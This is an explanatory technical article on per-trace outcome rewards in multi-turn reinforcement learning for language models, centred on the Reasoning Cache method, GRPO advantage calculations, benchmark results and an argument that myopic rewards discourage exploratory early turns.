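# Per-trace outcome rewards and exploratory early turns in multi-turn reinforcement learning for language models

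## What does it mean to reward each trace on its own?

A per-trace outcome reward is a training signal for language models that work on a problem over several rounds. Training software checks the answer at the end of each round and scores the round on that answer alone, giving 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The rule is easy to apply and takes little compute, but it ignores how a round helps later ones. A model may spend an early round listing cases or testing a method, end with a wrong guess, and still leave notes that let a later round succeed. That early round scores 0, and training then tends to make rounds like it rarer.

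In reinforcement learning, a program learns from scores on its own behaviour rather than from worked examples. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard vocabulary. An *agent* takes *actions* in an environment and may receive a *reward* after each one. It learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

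A language model is a policy in this sense. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) treats the prompt plus the tokens so far as the state, and the next token as the action. A larger unit is often more convenient for tasks with several rounds, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) treats the model's complete response in one round as a single action. With either unit, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts) produces response $y$ to prompt $x$.

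### One problem in three turns

*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its training method with a competition-style problem that also serves as a running example here. Mark writes the squares of several different positive integers on a blackboard. Each digit from 1 to 9 appears exactly once, and zeros do not matter. What is the smallest possible sum of the numbers on the board? The answer is 855, the sum of 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784.

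Suppose a model gets there slowly.

- **Turn 1.** The model notices that 7 is the awkward digit. Below 1,000, only three squares contain a 7 and repeat no digit: 576, 729 and 784. It tries 576, finds that 576, 324, 81 and 9 use every digit once, and answers 990. That is wrong. A short summary records the three candidates and the total so far.
- **Turn 2.** Starting from the summary, the model rules out 729. Every square below 1,000 that contains a 5 also contains a 2 or a 7, and 729 has used up both. (Squares above 1,000 cannot beat 990.) It has not yet looked at 784, so it answers 990 again. A new summary says that only 784 is left.
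- **Turn 3.** The model tries 784, finds 855 and answers correctly.

This run is invented. In the transcript that Wu and colleagues print, the first summary already lists the right squares.

A *turn* is one such round of generation. A *trace* is the reasoning and answer that the model writes within one turn, and a *trajectory* is the whole sequence of turns on one problem. Systems differ in what they pass from one turn to the next. Here it is a summary, so the model begins turn 2 with the problem $x$ and the summary but without the full text of trace 1. If $s_{t-1}$ is the summary after turn $t-1$, trace $t$ is a random draw from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, s_{t-1})$. The summary can be much shorter than the trace. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes a set-up with attempts of 16,000 tokens and summaries of at most 2,048. Systems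 can also pass on feedback from outside the model. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write fast programs for graphics chips, and each new turn began with the earlier programs, short accounts of the reasoning behind them, and the results of running them.

The scores come from a *verifier*, an automatic checker that may compare the final answer with a known one for mathematics, or run tests for code (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). A reward that depends only on the verifier's verdict is an *outcome reward*. The verifier in the running example checks only the final number, so a trace that answers 990 scores 0 however good its casework is, and one that reaches 855 through faulty reasoning still scores 1.

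### From a score to a change in the model

A score by itself changes nothing. Something has to turn it into an adjustment of $\theta$, and most current methods for language models use a *policy gradient*. The idea fits in a sentence: sample some responses, then make the better-than-average ones more probable and the worse-than-average ones less probable. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) gives the update for $M$ sampled responses in essentially this form:

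$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Moving the parameters in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ makes response $y_i$ more likely. The *advantage* $A_i$ is how much better the response scored than some baseline. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The step size $\eta$ scales the update.

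In the simplest version, $A_i$ is the reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the update moves the model towards a higher average rate of correct answers. Wrong answers have no direct effect because their weight is 0. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response makes the update less noisy without changing its expected direction. Wrong answers then have a negative weight, so any single update that includes one pushes the model away from it.

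Where should the baseline come from? Older methods trained a second network to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped that network and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. If the group's rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

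$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. With an outcome reward, every token in the response receives this same number.

Take eight attempts at turn 1 of Mark's problem. One of them happens to answer 855. The other seven are wrong, and the trace that found the three candidates and answered 990 is among them. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125. Bay and Yearick give the standard deviation for $k$ correct answers out of $G$ as $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{7}/8$, about 0.331. So the advantages are:

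- for the correct trace, (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ **+2.65**;
- for each of the seven wrong traces, (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ **−0.38**.

The eight numbers sum to zero. Their exact values depend slightly on the convention for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root would give about +2.47 and −0.35, but it would not change the signs, which are what matter for the argument.

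A lone success earns a large advantage because it is rare. Had four of the eight been correct, each right answer would have received +1 and each wrong one −1. Bay and Yearick prove that the update from the whole group equals the standard deviation multiplied by a contrast between the right and wrong responses. The standard deviation is 0.33 with one success in eight and 0.5 with an even split, so the lone success's large advantage does not mean that its group produces the largest update.

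If all eight answers in a group are wrong, each reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing. The same happens if all eight are right. All-wrong groups are common on hard problems. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on one attempt, all eight attempts fail about 66% of the time. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would contribute nothing on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates.

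### Which turn gets the credit?

GRPO specifies how to compare responses once they have scores, but not how to score a turn when the turns depend on one another. Scoring such turns is a case of the *credit assignment problem*, which is to decide how much each earlier action contributed to a result. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 described it as distributing the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. In their survey, they found that researchers broadly agree on the informal question but much less on how to define "credit" mathematically.

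Zhang splits the question for language models into which turn mattered and which tokens within that turn mattered. GRPO treats all tokens in a response alike, which Zhang calls crude but workable for shorter trajectories. The problem gets worse as trajectories get longer. In one software-repair set-up that the survey cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. A single score for the whole run gives a bad step at turn 3 the same penalty as each of the dozens of sound steps after it.

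Mark's problem has three turns, with answers that are wrong, wrong and right. We can score them in three natural ways. Let $r_t$ be 1 if the verifier marks the answer in turn $t$ correct and 0 otherwise, so $r_1 = r_2 = 0$ and $r_3 = 1$.

| Reward rule | What turn $t$ receives | Turn 1 (990) | Turn 2 (990) | Turn 3 (855) | Myopic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-trace outcome reward | its own verdict, $r_t$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
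| Shared final reward | the verdict on the last turn, $r_T$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Discounted future reward | $\sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i$ | $\gamma^2$ | $\gamma$ | 1 | No, if $\gamma > 0$ |

Wu and colleagues use the per-trace rule. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared final reward instead. Its model also reasons in rounds linked by summaries, but the verifier checks only the last output, and every round of the trajectory receives the same reward, which is scaled down when the model takes more rounds. Their reason is that a good first summary makes later success possible without containing the answer, so it should be rewarded when the trajectory succeeds.

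The discounted rule multiplies each later reward by a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, once for each turn between that reward and the turn being scored. With $\gamma = 0.4$, the value Baronio and colleagues chose for their final training run, the three turns of Mark's problem would receive 0.16, 0.4 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.8$ they would receive 0.64, 0.8 and 1.

The rules differ in other ways on other trajectories. If the model answers right, wrong, wrong, the per-trace and discounted rules both give 1, 0, 0, while the shared final reward gives 0 to every turn, including the correct first one. If the model answers wrong, right, right, the discounted rule gives turn 2 more than turn 3, $1 + \gamma$ against 1, because turn 2 was right and a right answer also followed it. Baronio and colleagues first tried a version of the shared reward that gave every turn the *best* score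 anywhere in the trajectory, which would give 1 to all three turns of right, wrong, wrong.

These numbers are all rewards, but the model learns from the advantage, which compares each reward with the group average. If every sampled trajectory for a problem ends in 855 and receives the same final reward of 1, each reward equals the average, so the update is zero for good and bad turns alike.

### What "myopic" means here

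A *myopic* reward ignores the effect of a turn on later turns. Setting $\gamma = 0$ in the discounted rule removes every later term and leaves $r_t$, so the per-trace reward is equivalent to a discount factor of zero between turns. Wu and colleagues describe their approach as myopic. The shared final reward is not myopic, since turn 1 is rewarded when turn 3 succeeds.

The per-trace reward is short-sighted only between turns, where one trace ends and the summary replaces it. Within a trace, the first token of a 16,000-token attempt receives the same advantage as the last, based on the answer at the end. A model trained this way can still learn to try three approaches and discard two, provided that it does so within one trace.

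*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in a related sense for a different kind of training, in which a model learns from comparisons between alternative pieces of text at each step of a research task. These comparisons show which search query looks better at that step, but they don't show which query caused a report to fail.

### Two meanings of "exploration"

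"Exploration" is the more treacherous term, because reinforcement learning uses it for two things.

One is random variation during training. GRPO compares the eight attempts at Mark's problem, so they need to differ. The variation comes from drawing tokens at random, and engineers can adjust the amount with a setting called temperature (Baronio and colleagues used 0.9). That team reports that its training may preserve the model's "exploration capacity" because the best result among $k$ parallel trajectories keeps improving as $k$ grows. Both the variation and this improvement can occur without any single trajectory investigating anything.

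The other is information-gathering that the trained model does deliberately to solve a problem, such as listing the squares that contain a 7 before committing to one of them. Wu and colleagues use the word similarly when they sort traces by strategy, counting a trace as exploration if the model deliberately pursues a different approach from the one in the summary. The term *exploratory turn* is narrower still, and means a turn that gathers information or tries an approach for the benefit of later turns but is unlikely to be correct itself. Wu and colleagues would count a switch of approach that promptly yields the right answer as exploration, but such a switch sacrifices nothing because it earns the full per-trace reward.

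The objection to per-trace rewards concerns this deliberate kind of exploration. Raising the temperature would make the eight first attempts at Mark's problem more varied, and one of them might well list the candidates. But if it then answered 990, it would still score 0.

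## How does Reasoning Cache training use per-trace rewards, and how well does it work?

Reasoning Cache (RC) is a method for running and training language models. Wu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released it in February 2026. They wanted a model that trains only on short traces but keeps improving when it reasons for much longer. Their training step uses the per-trace outcome reward, which they list among the method's limitations.

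### The decoding loop

Models trained on single responses of limited length tend to stop near that length or, when they run past it, to repeat themselves. RC keeps each stretch of writing short. The model writes a trace of at most 16,000 tokens and condenses it into a summary of at most 2,048. The software then discards the trace, and the model starts a new one with only the problem and the summary in view. With $z_t$ for the trace in turn $t$ and $s_t$ for the summary after it, the two sampling steps are

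$$z_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I_R, x, s_{t-1}), \qquad s_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I_S, x, z_t, s_{t-1})$$

The same model reasons under instruction $I_R$ and summarises under instruction $I_S$. The first summary, $s_0$, is empty. Because the summariser also receives the previous summary, $s_3$ can keep a fact from turn 1 that is missing from trace 3. The last trace contains the final answer.

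Wu and colleagues first ran the loop on models with no special training. Their main model was Alibaba's four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. On the November 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), running twelve turns instead of one raised its accuracy from 39.8% to 56.7%. When each turn received the whole previous trace instead of a summary, with an instruction to improve it, accuracy reached only 50.0%. Wu and colleagues attribute RC's gain to the fact that models are often better at summarising an attempt and reasoning from the summary than at solving the problem from scratch.

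Each RC turn has to be long enough for a complete attempt, because a per-trace outcome reward needs an answer to check in every turn. About 99% of this model's traces end with an answer when the limit is 16,000 tokens, but at 4,000 nearly half break off early and accuracy falls substantially.

### The training objective

Training targets one skill, which is reasoning well from a summary. In slightly simplified notation, the objective is

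$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; t \sim U\{1,\dots,T_{\text{train}}\}} \Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, s_t)} \big[\, r(x, z') \,\big] \Big], \qquad |z'| \le 16{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

Here $t$ is a turn drawn uniformly at random, $s_t$ is the summary from that turn, and $r(x, z')$ is the outcome reward for the new trace $z'$. Wu and colleagues set $T_{\text{train}}$ to 3. For each problem, one training step runs like this:

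1. The model goes through the loop for three turns, and the software keeps the three summaries.
2. The software picks two of the three at random.
3. From each of those two, the model writes eight new traces.
4. The verifier checks the final answer of each new trace.
5. GRPO compares the eight traces that share a summary, and the software updates the model.

(As printed, the objective begins with the first summary. The first stage of training also covers the opening turn, where there is no summary yet.)

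After turn 2 of Mark's problem, the summary lists 784 as the only number left to try. If six of the eight new traces reach the correct answer, 855, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct trace has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The summary made success likely for all eight traces, but because they all started from it, comparing their rewards doesn't measure how good the summary was, or how good the trace it summarized was.

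The software does not summarise the 16 traces that earn rewards or continue from them. The summaries come from the separate traces in step 1, which earn no rewards. So a scored trace has no later turn whose success could count in its favour.

At test time the model runs for 12 turns or more, but each training step runs only three, so starting every step from nothing would train the model only on early summaries. Wu and colleagues therefore keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past data for reuse in training. During the first pass over the problems, the model starts each one from nothing and the software saves every summary. From the second pass on, the software draws a saved summary, runs the loop for three more turns, trains on traces from the new summaries, and overwrites the old ones. Training can thus reach turn 6 in the second pass and turn 9 in the third while running only three new turns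 each time. The saved summaries come from an older version of the model, but this isn't a problem for the update because a summary is part of the prompt here, and the update doesn't try to make it more or less likely.

The authors trained on about 5,700 problems from a collection of roughly 50,000, after dropping those that the untrained model solved in at least 70% of 64 attempts. For a second stage, the only one to use the buffer, they added about 500 problems that the untrained model had failed. They have released the resulting model, RCT-4B, along with the code and both training sets.

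### Why the authors chose a myopic reward

Scoring every turn at once let Wu and colleagues "avoid credit assignment across iterations". They also expect the approach to do no harm as long as each turn makes roughly steady progress. Training with a length limit normally makes a model stop early, but they argue that this matters less in RC because the loop starts another turn.

The other consideration was computation. For long responses, most of it goes into attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones, and attention computation grows with the square of the length. One unit here is the attention computation for a single 16,000-token trace. By the paper's formulas, ordinary reinforcement learning with eight samples per problem, each as long as 12 traces, takes 8 × 12² = 1,152 units per problem, while an RC step takes 3 + 8 × 2 = 19.

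Nearly all of that saving comes from keeping the traces short, and a reward for later success could keep them just as short. The software would have to summarise each of the 16 scored traces and run at least one more trace from each summary to credit them with the result of one later turn. Not counting the summaries, one extra trace each would nearly double the compute, from 19 units to 35, and a single follow-up trace would be a noisy measure of what the earlier one contributed. But 35 is still far below 1,152, so compute alone is not enough reason to choose a myopic reward.

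*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same choice in a different system. It trains a model to solve competitive programming problems in rounds. The model writes a program, judges whether it is correct, and rewrites it if the judgement is negative. A program earns 1 if it passes the tests, and a judgement earns 1 if it is right about the program. The paper also describes a version with a discount factor, $\gamma$, in which a wrong program could still earn something for being easy to diagnose. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0 "for simplicity", because passing credit between turns would make training more sensitive to its settings. Their full system, which runs 16 such sequences in parallel, used about 7.6 million tokens per problem and beat GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting on 456 hard problems.

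### Results on mathematics and science

In the best-known result, accuracy on HMMT rises from about 40% to nearly 70% with a budget of 512,000 tokens, or 32 turns. The 40% matches the untrained model's score on a single trace, so the gain includes the effects of the decoding loop and the larger budget as well as the training. These effects are easier to separate when the number of turns is fixed. Wu and colleagues ran the loop for 12 turns on HMMT and AIME (an American school competition), and for 16 turns on IMO-AnswerBench (rewritten Olympiad problems) and FrontierScience (expert-written questions in physics, chemistry and biology).

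| Model and procedure | AIME 2025 | HMMT Nov. 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, one trace | 46.0 | 39.8 | 40.9 | 23.3 |
| Standard RL, one trace | 54.8 | 48.3 | 42.1 | 21.5 |
| Untrained model, RC loop | 59.4 | 56.7 | 46.3 | 29.5 |
| Standard RL, RC loop | 66.0 | 60.2 | 53.4 | 33.5 |
| Trained self-refinement | 60.4 | 61.3 | 52.2 | 33.5 |
| **RCT-4B, RC loop** | **74.9** | **66.3** | **58.0** | **34.1** |
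| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, one long trace | 81.3 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 25.7 |

On HMMT, the loop alone raises accuracy by 16.9 percentage points, and RC training adds another 9.6. On IMO-AnswerBench, the loop adds only 5.4 points and training adds 11.7. Per-trace training clearly helps, but a good part of the improvement people credit to RC comes from the loop without any training.

The standard RL model trained for the same number of steps and with the same two-stage curriculum, but on single responses of up to 32,000 tokens. When both models use the loop, RCT-4B leads by 8.9 points on AIME, 6.1 on HMMT, 4.6 on IMO-AnswerBench and only 0.6 on FrontierScience. HMMT has 30 problems, so the 6.1-point gap is about two problems.

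In *self-refinement*, each turn works from the full previous trace instead of a summary. Wu and colleagues trained this baseline in the same way as RC, with a reward for each trace's own answer. The comparison holds the reward fixed and varies what passes between turns, so RCT-4B's lead is evidence that summaries work better than full traces. The results also show that a myopic reward can produce a strong multi-turn model. How much a reward for later success would add is unknown, because Wu and colleagues did not train reasoning traces with one in the paper.

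Exploration should matter most on hard problems, and the authors separately tested competition problems that the untrained model had failed to solve in all 256 independent attempts. They measured *pass@16*, the share of problems that at least one of 16 runs solves. With 256,000 tokens per run, the untrained model in the RC loop reached 20% and RCT-4B nearly 35%. Sixteen runs of 16 turns also make 256 traces, so linking the attempts through summaries solved problems that the same number of separate attempts had not. Some of the 20% is probably luck, since a fresh batch of 256 separate attempts would likely solve a few problems too. Training with a per-trace reward evidently did not stop the model from making progress on problems it had initially failed to solve.

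The replay buffer accounts for much of the benefit at long token budgets. On AIME, the second training stage with the buffer improved on the first stage by 2.7 points at 16,000 tokens and 9.4 points at 192,000. Without the buffer, the gain at 192,000 tokens was about 4 points. In the first stage, training with three turns worked best, followed by two. The authors suspect that using four turns spreads the training signal too thinly over the early turns, including the first.

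### An outside test of the loop

Haoqun Cao and Tengyang Xie ran the RC loop as a baseline in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*. They did not train the models that did the reasoning, so they tested the loop but not the reward. On 220 competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored 42.9% when it stopped at its first completed attempt and 52.2% after eight attempts, which agrees with the original finding.

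The loop does badly on some tasks. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, the model sometimes concluded that a puzzle had no solution, and the summary carried this error into every later turn. Stopping at the first complete answer would have given 49.9%, compared with about 41% for the full run.

Another task put 64 multiplications into one prompt for a smaller model, which did poorly towards the end of each long attempt. Cao and Xie gave RC a perfect record of the answers so far, but accuracy on the last seven multiplications rose only from 4% after one attempt to 28% after eight. Their own method, which summarises every 2,048 tokens on this task, reached 80% on the same items in a single run. RC could not easily summarise at the same intervals and keep its per-trace reward, because a chunk that stops in the middle of a problem has no final answer to check.

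### The same method on proofs

*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a second model whose team includes all four RC authors, applied the method to Olympiad proofs. A proof can't be graded by comparing a final number with the right one, so another language model scores each proof from 0 to 7 against a rubric for that problem. One rubric gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it repeats. Each trace is still rewarded for its own output, but unlike right-or-wrong scoring, the rubric can give partial credit to an early turn that proves half the theorem. An early turn that only finds out which approaches fail probably still earns nothing.

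Training used three turns. To save time, a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 wrote the summaries. The mean reward tended to rise from one turn to the next. Qu and colleagues then compared the RC-trained model with one trained with standard RL. The two performed about equally well in a single turn, but the RC-trained model did better at every turn of the RC loop, and its lead was largest within the first three. This fits the earlier results, which also indicated that training on summaries mostly improves how well a model uses them.

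The final recipe added a stage before reinforcement learning in which the model imitated proofs by a much larger model. The finished QED-Nano scored 40.0% on the benchmark IMO-ProofBench with a single turn and 44.0% with three RC turns. Reinforcement learning barely changed the single-turn score on this benchmark, which was already 39.5% after the imitation stage. On a second benchmark, ProofBench, reinforcement learning raised the single-turn score from 33.3% to 44.9%. Generating several proofs in parallel and repeatedly merging them raised the IMO-ProofBench score to 56.9%, using about 22 times as many tokens as a single turn.

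QED-Nano often uses long calculations where a structural idea would do, especially in geometry. Qu and colleagues think this "likely reflects the style of reasoning that current RL procedures optimize for", and they name broader exploration of strategies as an open challenge. They also observe that most language models do the same, so this tendency is weak evidence about per-trace rewards in particular.

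### The limitation the authors describe

Wu and colleagues write in their conclusion that rewarding individual correctness discourages strategies in which early turns do low-scoring exploratory work for later turns to exploit. They add in an appendix that training gives the model no incentive to produce reasoning that is worse for the current turn but valuable later, such as trying an alternative approach or collecting information for later turns. They think this could matter most on very difficult problems, where they expect that a non-myopic version of RC might do significantly better. They don't offer such a version because they consider it hard to design a reward that encourages contributions across several turns. Their one attempt to reward later success, which rewarded summaries and not traces, made the results worse.

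This argument is based on the form of the objective. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether exploration declined, and they counted strategies only in the untrained model. Another language model read each summary with the trace that followed and classified how the trace used the summary. Verifying earlier work was the most common category, and in a substantial share of traces the model explored a different approach or refined the old one. It ignored the summary in very few. The untrained model therefore already explores when it reads its own summaries. Finding out how per-trace training affects this behavior would require a second count on RCT-4B.

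Nobody appears to have published an analysis of how QED-Nano chooses strategies from turn to turn, although the model and code are public. The closest thing is an experienced evaluator's assessment of its proofs, which covered only the finished text. Repeating the original count would not be enough, because it would not separate exploratory turns from changes of approach that succeed immediately. A better test would track the traces that end in a wrong answer and measure how often they help the next turn succeed.

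There also seems to be no non-myopic extension of RC as of December 2026. Yan and colleagues use a shared final reward, but in a separate system with similar summaries. Cao and Xie address a different weakness of RC, namely that its training never improves the summaries. They reward a summary when the model's predictions of its next tokens change little after the summary replaces the full text, and they suggest that the same signal could train RC's summaries. This would help a summary preserve what an exploratory trace had found, but it would add no reward for writing such a trace. Zhang and colleagues' programming system would need only a $\gamma$ above zero to become non-myopic, but they left that change to future work.

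## Why does a per-trace reward discourage exploratory early turns?

Two turns are enough to show the effect that Wu and colleagues describe. The core of the argument is algebra and holds for any model. Whether a real model explores less depends on further assumptions, which researchers do not appear to have tested directly on reasoning traces.

### The missing term

On a problem $x$, the model writes trace $z_1$, a summariser condenses it into $s_1$, and the model writes trace $z_2$ from the problem and $s_1$. As before, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the verdicts on the two answers. To keep the algebra short, assume that a frozen model writes the summaries, as in QED-Nano's training, so that training changes only how the model writes traces. One more quantity matters, which is the chance that turn 2 succeeds after a particular first trace:

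$$V(z_1) = \Pr(r_2 = 1 \mid x, z_1)$$

With several turns, the policy gradient adds up one weighted term per trace. *R³L* (2026), a training method for multi-turn agents, gives the general formula in this form. With a per-trace reward, the weight is the trace's own verdict:

$$g_{\text{trace}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_1 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_1 \mid x) + r_2 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_2 \mid x, s_1) \,\big]$$

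If the aim is a correct answer at the end of turn 2, the gradient is instead

$$g_{\text{final}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, V(z_1) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_1 \mid x) + r_2 \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_2 \mid x, s_1) \,\big]$$

The parts for turn 2 are identical, so the per-trace reward trains the last turn correctly. The difference is in turn 1, where $r_1$ stands in the place of $V(z_1)$. If we wanted both answers to be right and added the two rewards, the multiplier for turn 1 would be $r_1 + V(z_1)$, and the per-trace reward would still leave out $V(z_1)$. Either way, the missing term is

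$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, V(z_1) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_1 \mid x) \,\big]$$

which is the push towards first traces that help the second turn succeed. Reasoning Cache has no such term because its objective treats each summary as a fixed input.

A learner with a discount factor of zero maximises only its immediate reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook that this loses nothing if the learner's actions affect only that reward, but otherwise it "can reduce access to future rewards".

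Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) addressed the same omission in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. They studied programs that act in a new environment, update their parameters on the data they collect, and then act again for a score. A well-known method called MAML adjusts the program so that the update leads to a good score, but gives no credit to the initial behaviour that supplied the data. Taking the full derivative adds a second term which, like the missing term above, multiplies the gradient for the initial behaviour by the later reward. With this term, the program learned a difficult grid game faster than with MAML, although MAML eventually reached a comparable score. Stadie and colleagues had expected the term to make early behaviour more exploratory, but they describe that interpretation as an open question.

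### A direct attempt and a survey

Suppose the model can use turn 1 for either a *direct attempt* or a *survey*. A direct attempt follows one approach to an answer, which is correct with probability 0.30. If turn 2 starts from the summary of that attempt, it is correct with probability 0.40. A survey compares several approaches and ends with little more than a guess, which is correct with probability 0.05, but its summary raises turn 2's probability of being correct to 0.70. In Mark's problem, a direct attempt might build a total around 576 and report it, while a survey might list 576, 729 and 784 and work out what each one rules out.

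In a group of eight first traces, four of each kind, the expected mean under the per-trace reward is (4 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.05) / 8 = 0.175. If the reward is for the second answer only, the expected mean is 0.55. Subtracting the group mean from each trace's reward gives the unnormalised advantage. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses this version, which omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| First turn | Correct in turn 1 | Correct in turn 2 | Average advantage, per-trace reward | Average advantage, second answer only |
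|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attempt | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.125 | −0.15 |
| Survey | 0.05 | 0.70 | −0.125 | +0.15 |

The two rewards push in opposite directions. Dividing by the standard deviation would enlarge the per-trace averages to about +0.31 and −0.31 without changing their signs.

Let $q$ be the share of first turns that are surveys. First-turn accuracy is $0.30 - 0.25q$ and second-turn accuracy is $0.40 + 0.30q$. Per-trace training raises first-turn accuracy by lowering $q$. If nothing else changes, it takes the model from an even mixture to no surveys, and the accuracy of the final answer falls from 0.55 to 0.40. Rewarding only the second answer would raise final accuracy to 0.70. Adding the two rewards also favours the survey, but narrowly, with a total of 0.75 against 0.70. If the second reward is multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$, the survey has the higher total only when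 $\gamma$ is above 5/6.

These probabilities are invented. The two rewards conflict only if a survey is worse now and better later. If one way of beginning is better both now and later, both rewards favor it.

In a real run, final accuracy may not fall, because turn 2 is improving at the same time. If training raised the chance of a correct answer in turn 2 after a direct attempt from 0.40 to 0.60, final accuracy would rise from 0.55 to 0.60 even as the surveys disappeared. RCT-4B's good benchmark results are therefore consistent with a loss of exploration, but they aren't evidence of one.

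The same trade-off arises in conversations with users, where a clarifying question answers nothing in its own turn but can make the next answer much better. In one example, *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compares two responses to a user who wanted a function for splitting a text file into words. One response guessed at the details and wrote code that turned out to be wrong, while the other asked about the details first. A language model judging immediate helpfulness rated the code higher, but rewards based on two or three simulated future turns scored the question much higher. On a document-editing task, models trained with these forward-looking rewards produced documents closer to the target, in shorter conversations, than models trained with the immediate reward.

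Human judgements may have the same bias. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that people who rank only the next response tend to prefer complete but presumptuous answers. Training on preferences that simulated users formed after one more exchange improved a measure of answer quality by 4 to 5% over the standard method on three models. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) rewards each question immediately for the information it brings in, which already favours asking, and also adds a separate value for later consequences. In all of these studies the information comes from another person, whereas a survey in Reasoning Cache has to produce it by reasoning. The nearest evidence from problem-solving comes from Baronio and colleagues, who remark that scoring each program on its own failed to reward weak early programs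 that led to fast ones.

### Why surveys lose ground

A survey that ends in a wrong answer scores 0, and GRPO makes surveys rarer by comparing them with direct attempts from the same starting point. If all eight traces in a group are surveys, their average advantage is zero, so training doesn't push the model away from surveying. If one survey is grouped with seven direct attempts, the expected group mean is about 0.27 and the survey's average advantage is −0.22. The penalty on each survey grows as surveys become rarer.

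Removing the baseline would not help, because a direct attempt would still be six times as likely as a survey to be reinforced. The probabilities of all possible first traces must sum to 1, so surveys would still become less likely.

The survey gets no credit for its benefit in turn 2 either, because all the traces that GRPO compares there start from the same summary and share that benefit.

In Reasoning Cache, the traces that supply the summaries earn no reward, but the same parameters produce both those traces and the scored ones. A model that learns to survey less in the scored traces will therefore survey less in the unscored ones too.

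### Which problems create the pressure

A per-trace reward penalizes surveys only when direct attempts sometimes succeed. If every trace in a group fails, all the advantages are zero. *CollabLLM* gives an example in which a score for correctness alone didn't favor either of two responses. Both scored 0, because one contained wrong code and the other asked a question instead of answering.

On a harder problem, a direct attempt might work 2% of the time and a survey never. With four traces of each kind, about 92% of groups contain no correct answer. The average advantage is +0.01 for direct attempts and −0.01 for surveys, less than a tenth of the size in the earlier example. Bay and Yearick give a more general version, in which a problem's weight in the unnormalised update is proportional to $p(1-p)$ for large groups, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the problem. At a success rate of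 1%, the weight is about 4% of its value at 50%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the weight to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and raises the 4% to about 20%.

So the pressure against surveys comes mainly from problems that direct attempts can solve, where surveys are least needed. But a language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a habit of committing early could spread from these problems to ones where it doesn't work. If training on each problem changed the model's behaviour only on that problem, the model would keep surveying on the hardest ones.

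That last step is a conjecture about real models, but there is decent evidence that training on some problems changes behaviour on others. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found that models undergoing reinforcement learning gave fewer different final answers to unsolved questions than the untrained models did in the same number of samples. A question that the model has never answered correctly contributes no reward gradient, so the answers to it should change only if training on other questions affects them.

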